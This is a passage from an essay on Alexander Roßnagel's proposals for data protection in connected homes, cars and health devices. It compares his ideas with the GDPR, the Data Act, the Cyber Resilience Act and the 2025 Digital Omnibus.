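They also claim that a controller whose new purpose fails the test can rely on any of the regulation's general permissions instead. This is doubtful. A 2015 draft by the EU's Council would have allowed something similar, but the final text lists only consent and certain statutes as exceptions to the test.

The European Court of Justice has since made the test more specific. In 2022 it ruled on Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider that had copied customer data into a test database to deal with a fault and then failed to delete the copy. The court required a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the original purpose and the new one. Repairing the service could have such a link to the customers' contracts, but Digi was not allowed to keep the copy for longer than the tests and repairs required. Both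 old principles worked in this case, which involved one company and one extra database. In the tenant's flat, several providers would have to apply the same test to each other's data, possibly within seconds.

### Von Grafenstein's defence of purpose limitation

The legal scholar Maximilian von Grafenstein starts from a similar difficulty in *The Principle of Purpose Limitation in Data Protection Laws* (2018) but is more optimistic. He had advised more than 100 startups whose founders could not reliably predict the next month, and he wondered how they were supposed to specify their future purposes. He concludes that purpose limitation protects individuals efficiently and can even enhance innovation if legislators combine it with co-regulation, in which companies and the state share the work of setting rules. He treats specifying a purpose as a way to discover risks, and purpose limitation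 as a way to control the risks that a later use adds.

In the tenant's flat, this approach would make it fairly easy to switch from using the readings for lighting to using them for heating, because the switch adds little risk. Passing the readings to her employer would add a great deal of risk and require a new examination. This approach handles changing purposes better than a fixed list does, and it comes close to Roßnagel's own proposal to direct purpose limitation against misuse.

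But a founder can consider the consequences before changing a product, and nobody is there to do so when a home system starts using data in a new way during the night. Standards would have to classify such uses beforehand, and the electricity meter shows how easily the people who write them could overlook one. The memory raises a different difficulty for von Grafenstein's approach. Its main risk comes from the original purpose, so a check on later changes would come too late. His approach would have to require the safeguards when the owner first switches the memory on.

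## Rules for technology and its makers, and what European law adopted

The rest of Roßnagel's programme requires little from the people whose data are collected. Passers-by cannot negotiate how a sensor uses their data, and few buyers of a device can judge what it does with theirs. He therefore wants legislators to regulate the systems and the companies that build them. He outlined these ideas in the Berlin lecture, and the 2016 book develops them for cars, homes and health devices.

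### Continuing rules alongside the first permission

Data protection law concentrates on a single decision, in which a statute or the data subject permits processing for a stated purpose, perhaps years before most of it takes place. Roßnagel and colleagues would keep this permission but rely more on rules about design and processing that the controller must obey at all times. When a family installs a networked heating system, for example, the old approach requires somebody to permit the temperature readings at that point. Continuing rules would also require the system to signal that it is collecting data, keep its privacy statement available and offer working protective settings for as long as it is used, including after software updates.

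The authors would also write some statutory permissions differently. A permission usually specifies a controller, a data subject and a purpose, which is difficult when a dozen companies handle the same data in changing roles. Legislators could start from a technology and its risks instead, as German law already did for video surveillance. A company using a particularly risky technology would have to take stronger security measures, publish a plan describing them and explain on request how it carries out the plan. The authors suggest such rules for connected cars, wearable devices and cloud computing.

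### Makers and architectures

In the Berlin lecture, Roßnagel argued that rules that bind only controllers will miss many of their aims, because controllers depend on manufacturers' design decisions. A shopkeeper who installs a ready-made camera system, for example, has no say in where its software stores the pictures. Roßnagel wanted to require manufacturers to check whether their products allow lawful processing, document the check for certain systems, warn buyers of any remaining risks and deliver products with the protective settings switched on.

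The book also proposes duties for particular products. Authorities would examine a car's data protection before approving the model for the road. Makers of devices and software for health data would have to explain the risks to users. For electricity meters, the authors criticised a draft German law that left customers to choose the setting that sends the least data. They wanted the meter operator to make it the default and let customers agree to send more. They also wanted to prevent suppliers from offering discounts for less protective settings.

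A company can monitor people much more easily if it holds data from many areas of their lives in one place than if the data stay scattered. Roßnagel developed this point in 2007. The 2016 book proposes that nobody should have to join a system that stores everything centrally, and that providers of important infrastructure should not be able to demand data they do not need. A car's personal data would normally stay in the vehicle, and the manufacturer's servers would receive only anonymous or pseudonymous data.

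Local storage protects a driver from the manufacturer, but not from an employer or a jealous partner with access to the car. The authors themselves note that design can do little where a home system needs extensive data to work, or where a company offers a free service in return for data. In the second case, the company loses money by designing the product to protect data, so it will not do so without pressure.

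### Whether technical limits can be broken

In both the lecture and the book, Roßnagel claims that people can break rules of conduct but not technical limits. The law does not have to forbid what technology prevents, so protective technology could make inspections and penalties unnecessary.

This is true of some hardware. A motion sensor without a microphone cannot record a conversation, even if its operator wants it to. But most limits in connected devices are set by software, and whoever controls the updates can remove them. Buyers may not even know what hardware they own. In February 2019 Google announced that its Nest Secure alarm system would respond to voice commands. Owners learned from this that the device contained a microphone, which the technical specifications had not listed. Google said that the omission was an error and that the microphone had never been on.

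Manufacturers can also evade limits on purpose. In 2015 the US environmental agency accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and apply the full exhaust controls only then. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. A function that limits data collection could likewise work in a laboratory test but not on the road. Outsiders can break in too. Also in 2015, two security researchers took control of a Jeep remotely through its entertainment system, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The 2016 book itself warns that third parties could read and alter data on their way to and from a car, which gave reason to phrase the claim more cautiously.

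A weaker version of the claim is right. Breaking a technical limit is harder than ignoring a rule, because it takes skill or access to the manufacturer's systems. Good default settings also protect buyers who never change them. Authorities still need to carry out inspections, but they can inspect a few manufacturers and their updates instead of thousands of operators.

### Sensor data that may become personal

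Data protection law applies only once data concern an identified or identifiable person. Roßnagel wants precautionary rules that apply earlier. They would cover collections of sensor readings, data about surroundings and pseudonymous preferences if someone could later link them to a person or intends to do so. For example, the operator of a motion sensor in a stairwell would have to limit and protect its readings before anyone combined them with a door lock's log. Rules that applied only once the data were combined would come too late for the readings already collected.

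The authors consider making companies estimate how easily someone could re-identify people from anonymous data. Some data protection rules would then apply wherever the risk is high. They recognise that a company would have an interest in a low estimate, and suggest that legislators could define the risky types of data themselves.

This category would be difficult to keep small. Someone could combine almost any reading from an inhabited building with other information, and rules for all such readings would treat a thermometer in the cellar like a sensor in the bedroom. Requiring that somebody intends to make the link would narrow the category considerably, but an authority could seldom prove that intent.

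### Audits, certificates and collective oversight

Roßnagel expects developers to cooperate only if they benefit. He argues that companies should be able to undergo voluntary audits, obtain certificates for their products and advertise with both. Independent testers could publish rankings, and public authorities could prefer certified products. If companies competed in this way, he argues, they would reach the design goals "almost" automatically.

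Certificates would address a gap in the market, because a customer can compare the prices of two thermostats in a shop but cannot see what they send to their manufacturers. Even so, "almost" automatically seems too hopeful. From 2001 the Federal Data Protection Act provided for data protection audits, but legislators never passed the further statute needed to introduce them. The GDPR also provides for certificates, but for a company's processing operations rather than for devices. The EU's data protection authorities did not approve the first Europe-wide seal until October 2022.

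Roßnagel also wants protection to depend less on individuals enforcing their own rights. Authorities would focus less on single records and more on how whole systems work and affect people and society. Associations and competitors should be able to sue. This would help the courier at the doorbell camera, who is unlikely to go to court over a few seconds of video.

The European Court of Justice has since ruled that national law may allow such lawsuits. In April 2022 it accepted lawsuits by consumer associations over data protection violations, even without instructions from a data subject. The case came from vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, which had sued Facebook's parent company, Meta. In October 2024 the court also accepted lawsuits by competitors, in a dispute between two pharmacists over sales through Amazon.

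### Neutral towards technology or towards risk

The 2016 book sharply criticizes the GDPR. The EU's legislators wanted technology-neutral rules, and the authors support this insofar as it keeps the law from blocking new techniques or needing revision for each one. They object that the GDPR is also neutral towards risk, because it applies the same general rules to buying rolls at a bakery and to comprehensive personality profiles from a smart home. Its 50 articles of substantive law address problems on which Germany had thousands of provisions, and none of the 50 deals specifically with connected cars, homes or health devices.

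There are good arguments for general rules. The GDPR's recitals justify technological neutrality by the risk of circumvention, since a company could design its products around a list of regulated techniques. Specific laws also take a long time to pass. In 2018 Roßnagel cited the draft ePrivacy Regulation, with its special rules for communications and users' devices, as evidence that the EU could write law for particular risks. The Commission had proposed the regulation in January 2017 and wanted it to apply from May 2018. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the draft because it expected no agreement. Meanwhile, the GDPR applied to voice assistants and doorbell cameras without amendment.

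The regulation does take some account of risk. It has stricter rules for health data, requires security measures in proportion to the risk, and requires controllers to assess high-risk processing beforehand. A bakery with a list of regular customers therefore has fewer duties than a company that profiles households. Roßnagel answered in 2018 that this approach mainly exempts most controllers from certain duties. It still does not specify what a smart home provider must do about the dangers particular to smart homes.

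His best evidence is the EU's 2015 regulation on eCall, the system that makes cars call for help automatically after a serious accident. Manufacturers must ensure that the system does not constantly track the car and that it continuously deletes all stored data except the last three locations. The regulation addresses these specific risks but lets engineers choose the technique, and authorities check the result when they approve the car. But eCall has one narrow purpose, and home systems are harder to regulate this way because they acquire new purposes. Legislators could write comparable rules for a few dangerous functions, such as recording in bedrooms, and would still need general law for everything else.

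### What the GDPR adopted

The regulation adopted several parts of the programme. It requires data protection by design and by default, which means building protection into a system and delivering it with the protective settings switched on. Controllers must consider protective measures both when they choose their technology and while they use it. Roßnagel and colleagues call this progress but criticise its limits.

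Their main objection is that the duty binds only controllers. The recitals merely say that manufacturers should be encouraged to take data protection into account. The gap is smaller for many connected devices, because a manufacturer that also runs the cloud service is usually a controller itself. The gap matters most for products that other people operate, such as the shopkeeper's cameras.

The rule on default settings has a different weakness. It allows only data necessary for the purpose to be processed by default, but the controller chooses the purpose. If a company declares a purpose that needs every available reading, it can deliver the device with all data collection switched on.

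Controllers may also take costs and the state of the art into account when they design a system. The authors concluded that authorities would be practically unable to check or punish violations, which was too pessimistic. In November 2022 the Irish data protection authority fined Meta €265 million for violating the design and default duties, after data on some 533 million Facebook users appeared online.

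Two other innovations, impact assessments and higher fines, support the design duty. Before starting high-risk processing, controllers must describe it, assess its necessity and risks, and set out countermeasures. If the risk would remain high, they must consult the authority. This comes close to the preventive checks Roßnagel wanted, although companies assess themselves and do not have to publish the result. Fines can reach €20 million or, for companies, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The book predicted that such penalties would improve compliance.

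### From criticism to amendments

In 2018, shortly before the GDPR began to apply, Roßnagel still thought that it did not even begin to meet the challenges of the internet and ubiquitous computing. He thought its real innovation was enforcement. Authorities could now prohibit unlawful processing and impose large fines, and citizens and associations could complain or go to court. Roßnagel, who would head a data protection authority less than three years later, added that all this depended on giving the authorities enough staff and money.

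He also saw the regulation's many gaps as a chance for member states to try out rules for particular risks, and for the EU to later adopt those that worked. But German legislators had used this freedom almost entirely to permit more processing and restrict people's rights.

The next step was a report for vzbv. Roßnagel and Geminn (2019), in *Evaluation der Datenschutz-Grundverordnung aus Verbrauchersicht* ("Evaluation of the General Data Protection Regulation from the Consumer's Perspective"), acknowledged that the GDPR had improved the position of consumers in many respects. They suggested 28 changes to its wording, and separately discussed conceptual problems that new wording would not solve. Several of their proposals would affect connected devices:

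- The design duty would extend to manufacturers, and the board of EU data protection authorities would specify what it means for particular technologies or sectors.
- Default settings would permit only the data that a service needs in order to function.
- The exemption for personal and family activities would apply in full only to low-risk processing. Selected GDPR rules would apply to riskier cases.
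- Special rules would govern how companies present information about particular technologies, so that it fits the situation and covers only the processing about to take place.
- The right to transfer data to another provider would include data that a person causes, as well as data that she supplies.

The change to default settings would close the gap in the present rule, because a thermostat maker could no longer declare advertising one of its purposes and switch on the data collection for it by default. Narrowing the household exemption would help dinner guests in a networked home, but it would also turn some hosts into controllers with legal duties. The effect would depend largely on which duties the legislators chose.

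Roßnagel and Geminn published their proposals as a book in 2020. The Commission completed its first evaluation of the GDPR in June of that year. It concluded that the regulation had largely met its objectives and proposed no amendments.

### The Data Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU has since imposed duties on manufacturers through other laws, including the Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025. Connected products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must give users easy, secure and free access to the data the products generate, directly from the product where feasible. Before a sale, the seller must state what kind of data the product can generate and how much, whether it does so continuously, where it stores the data and how the user can erase them.

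This is close to the explanation of a system's structure that Roßnagel wanted in place of constant notices. The access right also matches a proposal in the 2016 book to let car owners use their cars' data so that they could choose an independent garage. But the Data Act is mainly meant to increase the use of data, and users can have their data sent to other companies. Its rights belong to the product's owner or renter. A guest whom the product records has no right of access under the Act and has to rely on the GDPR, which takes precedence if the two laws conflict.

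The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 comes closer to the missing design duty, although it is a law on the security of hardware and software. Manufacturers must deliver products with secure default settings, protect the data in them and allow users to delete their data permanently. They must also ensure that a product processes only the data necessary for its intended purpose. They generally have to provide security updates for at least five years. From 11 September 2026, they must report security holes that attackers are exploiting. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

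The rule on necessary data therefore binds manufacturers directly, as Roßnagel had demanded. But it has the same weakness as the GDPR's rule on defaults, because the manufacturer determines the intended purpose. Manufacturers may also assess most products themselves, though stricter procedures can apply to some, including smart locks, security cameras and baby monitors. Cars and medical devices have separate rules and fall outside the act, but it covers fitness bands and other wearables that monitor health without being medical devices. Of the three fields that the 2016 book examined, the act therefore leaves out connected cars and part of health technology.

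### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR on 19 November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under one of them, information would not count as personal data for a company that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if another company could. The operator of the stairwell sensor could then argue that the GDPR does not apply to its readings as long as it has no access to the door log. Roßnagel's precautionary rules, by contrast, would protect the readings before anyone can link them to a person.

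Another part of the package is similar to his "alter ego" idea. It would require websites to accept users' machine-readable signals of consent or refusal. The Commission's proposal does not extend the GDPR's design duty to manufacturers.

The journalist Dachwitz (2026) reported in *„Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen“* ("Neither Especially Strict nor Especially Lax, but Balanced") that the negotiations were under way in October 2026. Moritz Hennemann, who had become Germany's federal data protection commissioner a few days earlier, welcomed the debate and said that the GDPR had to become easier to understand and apply.

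Germany is also debating who should supervise companies, which is mainly the job of the state authorities. The federal government wants to transfer this task to Hennemann's office, which he considers sensible if he gets more staff. According to Dachwitz, the state authorities, including Roßnagel's office in Hesse, reject the plan and prefer to improve supervision within the federal system. Roßnagel's programme could support either side. A central office could employ specialists and examine a product once for the whole country, while several independent authorities would reduce the risk of one lenient regulator deciding for everyone.
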